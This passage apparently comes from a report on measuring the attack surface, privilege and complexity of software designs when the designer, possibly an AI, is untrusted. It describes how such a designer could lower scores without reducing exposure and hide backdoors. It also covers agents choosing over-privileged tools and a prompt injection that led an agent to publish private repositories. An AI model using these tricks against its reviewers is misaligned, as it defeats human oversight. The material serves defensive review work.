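The best argument for reducing the attack surface comes from attacks that failed. The Sasser worm used a flaw in a Windows interface that anyone could reach in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. It did not affect Windows Server 2003, where Microsoft had restricted the interface to local administrators to reduce the attack surface. Manadhata and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, but the reason the restriction worked is clear. Closing an unnecessary entry point protects against every flaw behind it, including undiscovered ones.

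### Weights, verified code and security tools

The researchers chose the values 5, 4 and 3 for privilege using their own judgment. These values make little difference to how the mail servers rank on methods, because Courier has so many more entry and exit points that it scores higher with almost any values. They matter much more for two file servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, which have 107 and 109 entry and exit points. The researchers varied the gaps between successive levels of privilege and between successive levels of access rights.

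| Gap between privilege levels | Gap between access levels | ProFTPD | Wu-FTPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 349.7 | 444.6 |
| 17 | 6 | 1,785.3 | 1,672.1 |

They advise a medium gap for privilege, so that both privilege and access rights influence the result. Even then, either server can score higher, depending on the values for access rights. Reviewers can limit this problem by fixing the weights before they see the designs and then checking whether other reasonable weights would reverse the result. The designer should not choose the weights.

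Another objection concerns the assumption that every method is vulnerable. In ordinary risk analysis, the risk from a method is the probability that it contains an exploitable flaw, multiplied by the consequences. Since these probabilities are hard to estimate, Manadhata and colleagues set them all to 1. This choice is cautious, but it ignores what a reviewer has learned from verification, so a method with a machine-checked proof counts as much as one that nobody has tested. Reviewers could use a lower probability for methods that a proof covers, as long as they remember that the specification may omit the property that an attacker wants to break.

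In *A Survey on Security Metrics*, Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016) point out that uninstalling a security program reduces the attack surface without necessarily making the system safer. A virus scanner, for example, reads incoming files and often has high privilege, so it adds entry points with high ratios. These entry points raise the score, but the attacks that the scanner stops don't lower it. A reviewer who picks the design with the lowest score may therefore choose the one with the fewest defenses.

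The measure also covers only attacks that send data into a system or receive data from it through the listed resources. It excludes side channels, such as the time a password check takes, and memory faults, such as the flipped bit in Dullien's example.

### Competing definitions

A designer who reports a "small attack surface" may mean something quite different from the three sums. *Attack Surface Definitions* (Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 644 works that use the term and found that 459 of them, or 71 percent, neither defined it nor cited a definition. It found six themes among the definitions that other works cited.

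| Theme | What makes up the attack surface |
|---|---|
| Methods | Methods, channels and data in the system |
| Adversaries | All the ways an attacker could cause damage |
| Flows | The paths that data and control take through the system |
| Features | A list of specific features open to attack, such as ports and running services |
| Barriers | The protections that keep attackers out |
| Reachable vulnerabilities | The flaws that users can reach |

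The last two definitions are particularly misleading for a reviewer who expects the first. If the attack surface consists of barriers, a larger one could be better. If it consists of reachable vulnerabilities, a design without vulnerabilities has no attack surface, so a designer could report zero attack surface for any design in which nobody has found a flaw yet.

People who agree on a definition can still overlook parts of the surface. *A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces* (Moshtari, Okutan and Mirakhorli, 2021) examined 810 vulnerability reports and 634 entries in a catalog of common weaknesses, recording where each attack entered, what it targeted and what made it possible. It identified 254 components that earlier studies had not listed. Those studies had covered only 8 of the 119 components at the source code level.

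Part of this gap is a difference in detail. Many of the additions, such as web request headers and security certificates, are inputs that the Manadhata-Wing definition already covers in general terms, but a reviewer working from that definition could still overlook them. The list also includes plugins, installers and software updates. A reviewer who examines only the running program could easily miss an installer.

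### Later attempts to find the surface that matters

Critics of the original score have mostly tried to narrow it to the parts that attackers are likely to use. Nayak, Marino and colleagues (2014), in *Some vulnerabilities are different than others*, noted that attackers never exploit some vulnerabilities. They proposed measuring the exercised attack surface, the part that real attacks have used. This also weakens the objection about security programs, since a program that nobody has attacked adds nothing to the exercised surface.

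Pendleton and colleagues reply that attackers may later use parts of a system that they have ignored so far. This becomes more likely as exploits get cheaper, because attackers then have less reason to leave any part alone. Dumitraș (2014), a co-author of the proposal, described signs that exploits were scarce at the time. In 2013 the developer of Blackhole, a kit of ready-made attacks for criminals, advertised a budget of $100,000 for exploits of flaws that were not yet public. AI models can now write some exploits cheaply, as in the Linux kernel attack described earlier. A more basic problem is that the exercised surface of a new design is empty, because nobody has attacked it yet.

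In 2016, Munaiah and Meneely used call graphs, which show which methods call which others, to measure how close each method is to entry points, exit points and dangerous system calls. They also used random walks through the graph to estimate risk. Theisen and colleagues report that the vulnerabilities in that study were near the attack surface. Distance from the surface could therefore help a reviewer decide which code to read first. It is a poor reason to skip the rest, since a designer can place a weakness deep in the graph or add intermediate methods to move it further from the surface.

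When a program crashes, it can record a stack trace, a list of the methods active at that moment. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015) uses these traces to find code that outside activity can reach. A full count of the code in a large system would include parts that never run after installation and probably have little effect on security. The stack-trace method also needs a history of use, and it works best for accidental flaws. Ordinary users are unlikely to trigger a weakness that requires a secret input, so the affected code may never appear in a crash report.

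Moshtari and colleagues describe a score for web applications with 22 dimensions in seven groups. Each application is a point in the space these dimensions define, and its score is its distance from the origin. The dimensions fit web software better than a count of C library calls does, but the score still depends on weights and combines unlike quantities into one number.

### Lowering the score without reducing exposure

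Howard noticed in 2003 that a developer could manipulate the Windows figures by putting many functions behind a single feature on the list. He dismissed the problem, hoping that software engineers were "beyond such silly games". That hope does not protect against an untrusted designer, and the more careful method of Manadhata and Wing can be manipulated in the same way.

The figure of 417.67 for Courier includes only direct entry and exit points, which are the methods that call a listed library function. A designer could write one new method to handle all input and another to handle all output, and have every other method use these two. The two new methods would then be the only direct points, and each would count once for each of the three combinations of privilege and access in Courier's rows of the table. The score would fall to 2 × (5/1) + 2 × (5/3) + 2 × (3/3) = 15.33, although the program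 would accept the same data and contain the same flaws.

Counting indirect points would defeat this version of the trick, since the old methods still receive the data, but the designer could respond by merging those methods into a few large ones. The channel count could also be too low, because reviewers find channels by watching the default installation run and would miss one that opens only after a secret input.

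A list of differences from a baseline is more useful here than a total. If the reviewer has a baseline, such as the present system or a trusted design for the same task, they can require the designer to justify every channel, shared file and privileged entry point that the baseline lacks. The reviewer should compile the list from the code rather than from the designer's description, and can reject additions that the specification does not require.

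Even a complete list would not reveal a backdoor behind an entry point that the system needs. The router backdoor described earlier, which skipped the login, used identification that browsers routinely send, so it needed no extra channel or entry point. Such a backdoor could also make the score too low, because the procedure assumes that everything behind the login check requires a login.

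## Measuring the privilege a design grants

The attack surface concerns how an attacker gets into a system, while privilege determines how much they can do once inside. The attack surface score includes privilege as half of its damage-to-effort ratio, but a reviewer can measure privilege directly. This is useful when the designer is not trusted, because a designer who has planted a weakness does not need to break in.

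The usual standard is the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, every program and user should have only the privileges needed for their job. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credits the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. The principle limits the damage from a mistake and makes review easier. If only three programs can change a file, a reviewer checking how it could be corrupted needs to read only those three.

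A reviewer can measure the privilege a design grants by the gap between granted and needed permissions, the number of requests a policy allows, the resources an attacker can reach from one component, or the amount of code that must be trusted.

### Granted and needed permissions

*Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) describes a task-management application with five small functions and one database table. A single policy gives every function the same six permissions, although each needs only one. The permission gap is therefore five out of six, or 83.3 percent. The function that lists tasks can also delete them, so an attacker who takes it over can destroy the data.

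Their tool, PrivLess, calculates this gap from source code. It finds the calls that each function makes to cloud services, looks up the permissions those calls need, and compares them with the permissions granted. Yeboah-Duako and Datta ran it on 789 public applications built for Amazon Web Services (AWS) and found excess permissions in 376 of them, or 47.7 percent.

Developers had granted 538,390 permissions in total, of which PrivLess judged 1,896 necessary. Wildcards, symbols (usually asterisks) that stand for any text, inflate the first figure because one short line containing a wildcard can grant all 106 actions of Amazon's storage service. The medians, nine permissions granted and one needed, describe a typical application better.

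PrivLess assumes that developers are honest. Some programs use permissions without an explicit call, such as to write logs, so the tool treats certain granted permissions as necessary even when it finds no use for them. An untrusted designer could also make an extra permission look necessary by adding a harmless call that uses it. A reviewer should therefore compare the permissions with the task rather than with the designer's code.

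*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the privilege granted through the rule files that tell AI coding agents how to work on a project. An attacker can use such a file to make an agent request permissions that the task does not need. Aletheia removes one permission at a time and runs the same task with and without it. It detected all 314 attacks in the researchers' test and wrongly flagged three of 85 harmless rules. This method can mislead when either of two permissions would be enough, because the task still succeeds when only one is removed, so both look unnecessary.

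### Comparing and counting allowed requests

A list of permissions does not show how widely each one applies. Permission to read one file and permission to read every file in an account each count as one permission. An access policy sets this scope with rules that allow or deny requests. A request specifies who wants to do what to which resource. There are too many possible requests to check individually, so analysis tools translate the policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows.

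Amazon's tool Zelkova uses such formulas to compare policies. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, give an example with two policies for a university course:

- Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers.
- Policy Y lets everyone read every file in the course folder, except that students cannot read the answers.

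Zelkova looks for a request that X allows and Y denies, and there is none. Y allows many requests that X denies, since Y lets any stranger read the answers. A test that tried only students and teaching assistants on these two files would pass both policies.

A reviewer can use the same comparison to set a limit, by writing a policy that allows everything a design should ever be able to do and nothing more. Zelkova then either proves that the design's policy stays within the limit or produces a request that exceeds it. It answers 99 percent of questions about real policies in under 160 milliseconds.

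The comparison shows whether one policy allows more than another but not how much more. *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) presents Quacky, a tool that counts the requests that make the formula true. One of the paper's examples is a simplified model of the policy behind a data breach at the bank Capital One, where an attacker took over an account role that could read far too much. The policy lets the role list and read stored files, and its resource field is a single wildcard. Eiers and colleagues assume that file names have at most 20 characters, chosen from a set of 66.

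| Files the role can read | Number of possible names |
|---|---|
| `*` | 2.50 × 10³⁶ |
| `firewall/*` | 1.05 × 10²⁰ |
| `firewall/log10` and `firewall/log20` | 2 |

The first wildcard matches every name of up to 20 characters, so the count is 66²⁰ + 66¹⁹ + … + 1. The second row fixes the first nine characters, which leaves at most 11 free characters and a count of 66¹¹ + 66¹⁰ + … + 1. Replacing the remaining wildcard with the names of two files reduces the count to two.

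These are possible names, and most of them belong to no file. A reviewer who knows which files exist can count only those. Otherwise, the count depends heavily on the assumed length of a name and can mislead. In another of the paper's examples, removing a wildcard entry cuts the number of allowed user IDs from about 83.9 billion to two. But on AWS, that kind of ID identifies a role, and the wildcard replaces the session name. The 83.9 billion IDs are all possible sessions of one role, and removing the entry would lock that role out.

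Counts are also a poor measure of harm. In December 2021 Amazon expanded a policy for its own support systems and accidentally let them read customers' stored files. Eiers and colleagues analyzed a simplified version, in which the number of allowed actions rose from 24 to 47. Removing the dangerous action reduces the number of allowed requests by only 20 percent, from 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ to 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵. The other additions, which Amazon kept, had multiplied the number by more than 10⁶⁶.

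Counting works better when the things counted are alike, as internet addresses are. Zelkova treats a policy as public if, among other conditions, it allows access from more than a set number of addresses (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024, *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies*). Comparing two whole designs is more reliable without counts. If design B's policy allows every request that design A's policy allows, an attacker who controls B can do everything through its permissions that they could do through A's.

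### Reach after compromise and trusted code

To account for harm, a reviewer can assume that an attacker has taken over one component and add up what they could damage from there. Tamimi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Surface Metrics and Privilege-based Reduction Strategies for Cyber-Physical Systems*, do this for the control systems of power grids. Each data item *d* has an impact, imp(*d*), such as the megawatts of supply lost if an attacker falsifies it. The impact of a process *p* is the sum over all the data that its privilege lets it access:

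imp(*p*) = Σ imp(*d*) for *d* accessible to *p*

Under this formula, a program that only displays readings has the same impact as the program that operates the circuit breakers if both run with the same privilege. Running them under separate accounts lowers the display program's impact score, even though its code stays the same.

The sum must include rights that the attacker can obtain with the ones they start with. On AWS, someone who can create a function and assign an existing role to it can run their own code with that role's rights. A reviewer can calculate the full reach by starting with the component's own rights, adding every right that those rights make available, and repeating until no new ones appear. The result covers only the present policies and doesn't measure what an AI could gain through the design over time.

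Yeboah-Duako and Datta found that 18.8 percent of their applications had unnecessary permissions of a kind that can be used to gain greater ones. Checking policies one at a time can miss such escalation. *Cloud resource protection via automated security property reasoning*, from Amazon, notes that preventing it often requires analyzing how resources in different services relate.

Privilege also determines how much code a reviewer has to trust. In Saltzer's example from Multics, an early operating system, the programs at the core could reach one another's data. To certify the component that shared out processor time, a reviewer had to inspect every core program that used pointers (variables that hold memory addresses), because any of them could have overwritten the component's table. The command processor ran outside the core without this privilege, so the reviewer could ignore it.

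The size of the trusted code is the number of lines in all components that could break a given security property. Suppose a design has 100,000 lines, all of which can read a secret key. If the designer moves the key into a separate process of 2,000 lines, a reviewer can read those lines and trust the operating system to stop the rest of the code from reading the key. One person can read 2,000 lines carefully, though they may still be unsafe.

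### AI-written configurations and agent tools

People grant too much privilege even without AI. *TerraProbe* (2026) cites a survey that found that 84.5 percent of repositories for Terraform, a language for describing cloud systems, granted administrator rights by default. A fair measurement of AI-written configurations therefore needs a human baseline.

In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) had 12 configurations of AI models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, carry out 100 deployment tasks. Three security scanners checked the 1,196 resulting files and 634 files written by people. Among files of similar size, the AI-written ones had 3.21 to 3.87 times as many findings per resource. More than half of the tasks asked for something insecure, such as an open port, but without those tasks the ratio was still at least 2.4 for every configuration.

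The scanners checked for every kind of misconfiguration, so these ratios do not measure excess permission alone. Of 38,803 findings, 2,849 concerned identity and access, though the scanners' rules left most findings without a clear category. There is less evidence about access policies specifically. *LLM-Driven Auto Configuration for Transient IoT Device Collaboration* (2025) cites research in which AI-written AWS policies tended to allow too much. Many were also incomparable with the correct policy, meaning they allowed some requests it denied and denied some it allowed. Vague instructions caused many of these errors.

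Prompt instructions made a large difference in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* by Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), which collected 510 configurations from each of seven models. Claude Opus 4's configurations passed one scanner in 4 of 134 cases when the prompt did not mention security and in 124 of 134 when it listed detailed requirements. The study covered storage, encryption keys and networks rather than permissions, but it suggests that a reviewer who wants narrow permissions should put them in the specification.

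AI agents also receive privilege through their tools. Many tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to other software. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) scanned the code of 2,562 MCP servers, the programs that provide the tools. It found network functions in 1,438 servers (56 percent), system functions such as starting other programs in 1,237 (48 percent) and file functions in 613 (24 percent). These figures show how powerful the tools are, but not how much of that power is unnecessary, since a search tool, for example, needs the network.

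*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding agent that needs only two read-only tools to summarize the open issues in one GitHub repository. With a common type of access token, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, for every repository the user can access. Anyone who manipulates the agent gains the combined capabilities of all its tools, as *MCP-38* (2026) points out. The excess privilege can also grow after the review because, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), almost all applications that use MCP automatically enable new tools when a server adds them.

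Agents often use more privilege than they need, even when they have a choice. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six chose an over-privileged tool more than 30 percent of the time. *FORTIS* (2026) tests whether an agent selects the least powerful skill sufficient for a task and then stays within that skill's limits. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that *FORTIS* found substantial over-privilege across ten frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

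### Rare, combined and powerful permissions

Some permissions are necessary but rarely used. A program may need permission to restore a database from a backup only once in several years, so that permission would look unnecessary in a month of activity logs or a short test. A reviewer who removes it may discover the mistake during an emergency. But if reviewers keep every permission that is said to be rarely needed, an untrusted designer has an easy excuse for asking for too many. It is safer to leave the permission out of the design and grant it for a limited time when someone needs it.

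Parkinson and colleagues propose a version of this for AI agents. An agent starts with few permissions and borrows others, drawing on a budget that refills over time. More powerful permissions use more of the budget, with suggested weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. Each loan ends automatically. Nobody has yet tested how well the scheme works.

Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. In one reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The attack needed an agent that could read untrusted text, read private data and send data out. A score that just adds up individual permissions does not capture the danger of the combination.

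The proposed scheme handles such cases by forbidding the full combination within one session. If φ is the fraction of a forbidden combination that the session already contains, the scheme multiplies the price of further permissions by 1/(1 − φ). When a session has one of three dangerous properties, the multiplier is 1.5. With two it is 3, and the system refuses the third. Returning a permission does not lower φ, since the agent may still have the private data it read.

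Finally, some programs need great power to do their jobs. A backup program has to read everything it backs up, and a payroll program has to move money. Either can have a permission gap of zero and still do serious damage, so a reviewer should look at reach as well as the gap. Another principle from 1975, separation of privilege, helps by requiring two independent keys for a sensitive action, so that neither holder can carry it out alone. For example, a payroll program could prepare the payments while a separate system that the designer did not write approves them.

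### Limits enforced from outside

Reach can serve as a bounding score if something outside the designer's control enforces the limits. Suppose the operating system lets a program read one folder and blocks its access to the network. Even if the entire program is a backdoor, it cannot read other folders or send anything over the network. The reviewer therefore has an upper limit on what the designer gains, even if an attack takes the designer no effort. The reviewer can set this limit without understanding the program's code, which matters when the designer is more capable than the reviewer.

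A limit inside the design gives no such guarantee. If the program checks its own permissions, the designer can write a check with a hidden exception. An agent's record of choosing low-privilege tools can help predict its choices but can't guarantee them, because the agent may choose differently when it matters. Parkinson and colleagues therefore treat the agent's planning model and its tool servers as possible attackers. Their guarantees depend on the system that issues credentials and on the access checks at each resource. These are part of the trusted code, and a flaw in them can break the bound.

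The bound also depends on a complete account of the design's access. Parkinson and colleagues exclude undeclared credentials and channels, which a designer could try to hide. The reviewer should issue the credentials and write the limiting policy, because a designer who writes it can include whatever permissions a later attack needs. A limit is also weak if an agent can lift it by asking its user. One vendor reported that users approved 93 percent of its coding agent's permission requests.

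## Using complexity and size as warning signs

Attack surface and privilege describe how a design connects to the rest of the world, but a reviewer can also measure the code itself. A simple tool can calculate the complexity of source code without running it. Complexity scores give some information about where accidental flaws are, though less than you would expect from security experts' frequent claim that complexity is the enemy of security.

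### Four common measures

- *Lines of code* measures length, usually without blank lines and comments.
- *Cyclomatic complexity*, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, counts the independent paths through a function.
- *Coupling* is how much a piece of code depends on other pieces. Two simple versions are fan-in, the number of functions that call a given function, and fan-out, the number of functions it calls.
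- *Code churn* is how much the code changed during development, counted in edits or in lines added, altered and deleted.

To calculate cyclomatic complexity, a tool draws the function as a graph. Each step is a node, and each possible move from one step to the next is an edge. For one connected function, Rascal's *McCabe's cyclomatic complexity* gives the formula as edges − nodes + 2. The following function rates how suspicious a login is:

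```python
def risk(login):
    r = 0
    if login.new_device:
        r = r + 2
    if login.new_country:
        r = r + 3
    if login.at_night:
        r = r + 1
    return r
```

The graph has eight nodes: the opening assignment, three conditions, three additions and the return. It has ten edges: one out of the opening assignment, two out of each condition and one out of each addition. The complexity is therefore 10 − 8 + 2 = 4, which is one more than the number of conditions. Since each condition can go either way, there are 2³ = 8 possible paths, but all eight are combinations of four basic paths.

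Cyclomatic complexity depends only on the decisions in the code. McCabe notes in his abstract, which the website IfSQ reproduces, that adding or removing ordinary statements leaves the complexity unchanged, so a function with a thousand lines and no conditions has a complexity of 1.

### Predicting which files are vulnerable

Researchers usually test these measures on an old version of a program. They calculate the measures and check whether a model based on them can pick out the files that later needed a security fix. Precision is the share of flagged files that are vulnerable, and recall is the share of vulnerable files that the model flags.

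In *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics*, Shin, Meneely and colleagues (2011) predicted which files were vulnerable in the Firefox browser and the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. They used 28 measures of complexity, churn and developer activity, such as how many people had edited a file. For Firefox, they combined 34 releases into 11 groups, trained a model on three groups at a time and predicted the vulnerable files in the next. For the kernel, they had only one release, so they repeatedly trained on nine tenths of its 13,568 files and tested on the rest.

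In both projects, at least 24 of the 28 measures differed in the expected direction between vulnerable and other files. The Firefox models had a recall of 68 to 88 percent. But precision was below 5 percent in both projects, because fewer than 1.4 percent of the files were vulnerable. For example, if 140 of 10,000 files are vulnerable, a model that flags 80 percent of these and 25 percent of the others will flag 112 vulnerable files and 2,465 others, for a precision of 4.3 percent.

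Complexity was a weaker measure than churn or developer activity. The researchers aimed for a recall above 70 percent with false alarms on fewer than 25 percent of the other files. None of the 100 kernel predictions based on complexity alone met that target, but more than half of those based on churn or developer activity did.

Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams (2010), in *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack*, studied Windows Vista, which has more than 40 million lines of code. They counted a binary (a compiled program file) as vulnerable if Microsoft changed it in a security update after release. They trained models on two thirds of the binaries and tested them on the rest, repeating this for 100 random splits. Median precision reached 67 percent for some groups of measures, but recall was only about 20 percent even with all the measures combined.

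Different training data probably explains part of the large difference between the two studies. Shin and colleagues trained their models on equal numbers of vulnerable and other files, which makes a model flag more files, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues kept the real proportions.

They also built a model that used only each binary's dependencies on other binaries. Its median precision was 60 percent, and its median recall was 40 percent, twice the recall of the ordinary measures. They suggest that dependencies indicate what a program does, such as connecting to the internet, and that some kinds of program are more likely to have vulnerabilities.

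*LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 simple code measures with language models on about 220,000 C and C++ functions from more than 750 projects. It scored each method by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. The simple measures together scored 20.3, the best language model 20.7 and random guessing 4.4. The number of local variables alone scored more than 90 percent as high as all 23 measures together.

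This near-tie probably does not hold for current AI. The best language model in the comparison has only 125 million parameters, and the models saw single functions without the surrounding code, which people often need to recognize a flaw. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) reports accuracies of 97 to 99 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 47 to 74 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini, but its much smaller set of examples does not allow a direct comparison. Newer models can also be inconsistent. Ullah, Khan and Khalid (2026), in *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization*, reviewed 23 studies and found that accuracy was not stable across evaluation periods. They recommend using the models to support human analysts rather than replace them.

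### Why size confuses the results

Longer files give programmers more opportunities to make mistakes, and they also tend to have more conditions, calls and edits. Any measure that grows with length will therefore correlate with vulnerabilities, even if it has no other connection to them. In Vista, total cyclomatic complexity, which counts paths through the code, correlated with the number of vulnerabilities no better than total lines of code did. The correlations were 0.276 for complexity and 0.281 for lines, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

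File size also affects how much reading a model saves. In Firefox, the models based on complexity flagged 22 to 34 percent of the files, but those files contained 74 to 85 percent of the code. Compared with choosing files at random, using these models reduced the code to read by 7 percent at best and increased it in the worst case.

Researchers can remove the effect of size by comparing code of similar length. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, made this adjustment statistically for 787,562 functions written by people and for AI-written versions of the same functions. For Java functions written by people, the correlation between cyclomatic complexity and defects fell from about 0.49 to 0.13. No measure had an adjusted correlation with vulnerabilities above 0.21 in any language, whoever wrote the code. The defects and vulnerabilities in this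 study are warnings from static analyzers, which look for suspicious patterns in code without running it, so some are false alarms.

### Applying a model to a new project

A model trained on one project reflects that project's coding practices. A 2,000-line file may be normal in an operating system but unusual in a small library. The record of known vulnerabilities also depends on how hard people have looked for them.

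Shin and colleagues cite a study of 14 web applications in which the correlation between complexity and vulnerabilities varied greatly between projects. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that their models may not work for other products, or even for newer versions of Windows. In Shin and colleagues' tests on Firefox, the predictions suddenly became worse for two of the eight groups of releases. Language models have a similar problem. According to *Data and Context Matter* (2025), they do well on the datasets they were trained on but considerably worse on unfamiliar code, partly because of wrong labels and duplicates in the data.

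A new design from an untrusted designer is particularly difficult to assess because it may have no development history. Measures based on history did best in Firefox and Linux, but an AI system can deliver a finished program in one piece, which leaves no edits to count. It could also invent a history that makes the program look stable.

### Simple code that is easier to exploit

Shin and colleagues give the usual argument that complexity favors the attacker. Complex code is hard to understand and test, so programmers leave more exploitable mistakes in it. In highly coupled code, it is also hard to trace where an input came from. Complexity also helps an untrusted designer, because a reviewer is more likely to miss a deliberate weakness in code they struggle to follow. The shorter of Dullien's two programs was the safer one, which fits the argument.

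But security often requires extra code. Each check of an input, a permission or an error adds a condition, which raises cyclomatic complexity by at least one. For example, adding the missing size check to the lean-zip archive reader would make it safer but more complex, so someone who chose the less complex version would get the one that crashes.

AI-written code provides larger-scale evidence. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared Python and Java code by people and AI models, and found that the AI-written code was simpler but had more high-risk vulnerabilities. In their 2026 study, which added C, three AI models wrote functions in each language from the descriptions that accompanied the human versions.

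| Language | Mean lines, human and AI | Mean cyclomatic complexity, human and AI | Functions with security warnings, human | Functions with security warnings, AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 12.8 and 6.6 | 4.0 and 2.5 | 5.6% | 5.7% to 8.0% |
| Java | 14.1 and 7.8 | 3.7 and 2.2 | 3.0% | 6.1% to 19.6% |
| C | 26.4 and 11.4 | 6.0 and 3.3 | 8.9% | 6.7% to 9.4% |

Improta and colleagues think the AI-written functions were shorter because they left out things like error handling and input validation. In Python and Java, these shorter, less complex functions had security warnings more often than the human-written ones. In C, similar shares of the AI-written and human-written functions had warnings, but the human-written code had more high-severity warnings, mostly about writing past the end of a block of memory.

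The models in that comparison are old or small by the standards of 2026. Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks, chosen from those where the earlier models had produced many warnings. Its functions were 79 to 99 percent as long as the human-written ones, depending on the language, but 30.2 percent of them had security warnings, compared with 22.7 percent of the human-written functions. The difference was clear in Python, borderline in C and not statistically significant in Java.

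AI systems also differ from one another. *Agent READMEs* (2025) found a median cyclomatic complexity of 2.00 for code from OpenAI's Codex, 1.37 for Claude Code and 1.00 for GitHub Copilot, although the differences were small relative to the spread. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined 37,623 code changes proposed by five AI agents and by people, and tracked the accepted changes for 90 days. The agents differed more from each other than from people on several measures of quality and maintenance. A reviewer should therefore compare an AI-written design with the same system's work on similar tasks, rather than with a general figure for AI-written code.

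### Splitting one function into four

A programmer can lower the complexity of the most complex function without changing what the program does. The login function above becomes four functions if each condition gets its own:

```python
def device(login):
    if login.new_device:
        return 2
    return 0

def country(login):
    if login.new_country:
        return 3
    return 0

def hour(login):
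    if login.at_night:
        return 1
    return 0

def risk(login):
    return device(login) + country(login) + hour(login)
```

The first three functions each have a complexity of 2, and the last has 1. The highest complexity has fallen from 4 to 2, although the program gives every login the same rating as before. Programmers often split functions like this for good reasons, such as making the code easier to read and test.

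Other measures move in the opposite direction. A third version replaces the conditions with arithmetic, since Python treats true as 1 and false as 0:

```python
def risk(login):
    return 2*login.new_device + 3*login.new_country + login.at_night
```

| Measure | Original function | Four functions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest complexity of any function | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of complexities | 4 | 7 | 1 |
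| Lines of code, without blank lines | 9 | 14 | 2 |
| Calls between these functions | 0 | 3 | 0 |

A reviewer can correct for splitting by counting the conditions in the whole program, where the total is still three. This correction fails for the arithmetic version, which has no conditions.

None of these numbers depends on what the code is for. If the designer changed the 3 to a 0 in any version, the program would ignore whether a login came from a new country, but every measure in the table would stay the same.

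### Directing an inspection

Complexity and size can help a reviewer decide what to read first, but they only predict weaknesses, since a serious weakness may need only one short, simple line. When Zimmermann and colleagues ranked Vista's binaries by predicted risk, the top one was vulnerable in 63 to 84 percent of the tests, depending on the measures used. Of the top ten, 42 to 62 percent were vulnerable. These are good results for a reviewer who has time to examine only a few binaries.

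A reviewer who wants to find most of the flaws has to read much more. For one group of Firefox releases, a model flagged 2,640 of about 11,000 files. Shin and colleagues estimate that an inspector reading one file a day would need more than seven years to get through them. *Systematization of Vulnerability Discovery Knowledge* (Munaiah and Meneely, 2019) reports that developers have made little use of such measures, partly because of false alarms and partly because the measures give them little idea of what to fix.

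The scores are more useful when reviewers compare functions of similar length and ask why one is much more complicated than the rest. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the low-scoring code, because a designer who knows how they choose what to read could put a weakness there.

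## Threat modeling and attack trees when the designer may be the attacker

Attack surface, privilege and complexity scores do not describe any particular attack. In threat modeling, an analyst works out what attackers might do to a system and what would stop them. *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) lists four questions from Adam Shostack, who headed Microsoft's threat modeling unit: what is the team building, what can go wrong, what should the team do about it, and was the analysis good enough? If the analyst also estimates the cost of each attack, the lowest cost can serve as a score. This cost can be very different for an outsider and for the designer.

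### Listing the threats

Microsoft's STRIDE method helps with the second question. The name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat:

- *Spoofing* is pretending to be another user or program.
- *Tampering* is changing data or code without permission.
- *Repudiation* is denying an action after taking it.
- *Information disclosure* is obtaining private information.
- *Denial of service* is making a system unavailable to its users.
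- *Elevation of privilege* is gaining access to protected resources.

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015), in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, describe the method in four steps:

1. The analyst draws a data-flow diagram, which shows how data moves between users, running programs and stored data, and lists the security assumptions.
2. The analyst matches each element of the diagram with the kinds of threat that apply to it.
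3. For each match, the analyst goes through a catalog of specific threats and drops those that the assumptions rule out.
4. The analyst writes a description of each remaining threat.

| Element of the diagram | Kinds of threat that apply |
|---|---|
| User or outside system | Spoofing, repudiation |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Stored data | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
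| Running program | All six |

Analysts also mark trust boundaries, the places where data passes between parts of a system that do not fully trust each other. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) marks eight in a healthcare assistant built on a language model and treats every data flow across them as a possible route for an attack. It identifies ordinary threats such as stolen credentials, as well as attacks on the model itself and prompts that manipulate the model into harmful behavior, and then uses this list to build attack trees.

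### Finding the cheapest attack

An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and breaks it down into steps. Some steps are alternatives, so the attacker needs only one of them. Others are joint, so the attacker needs them all. The analyst gives a cost to each leaf, which is a step with no further breakdown, and then works upward with two rules:

- The cost of a set of alternatives is the minimum of their costs.
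- The cost of a set of joint steps is the sum of their costs.

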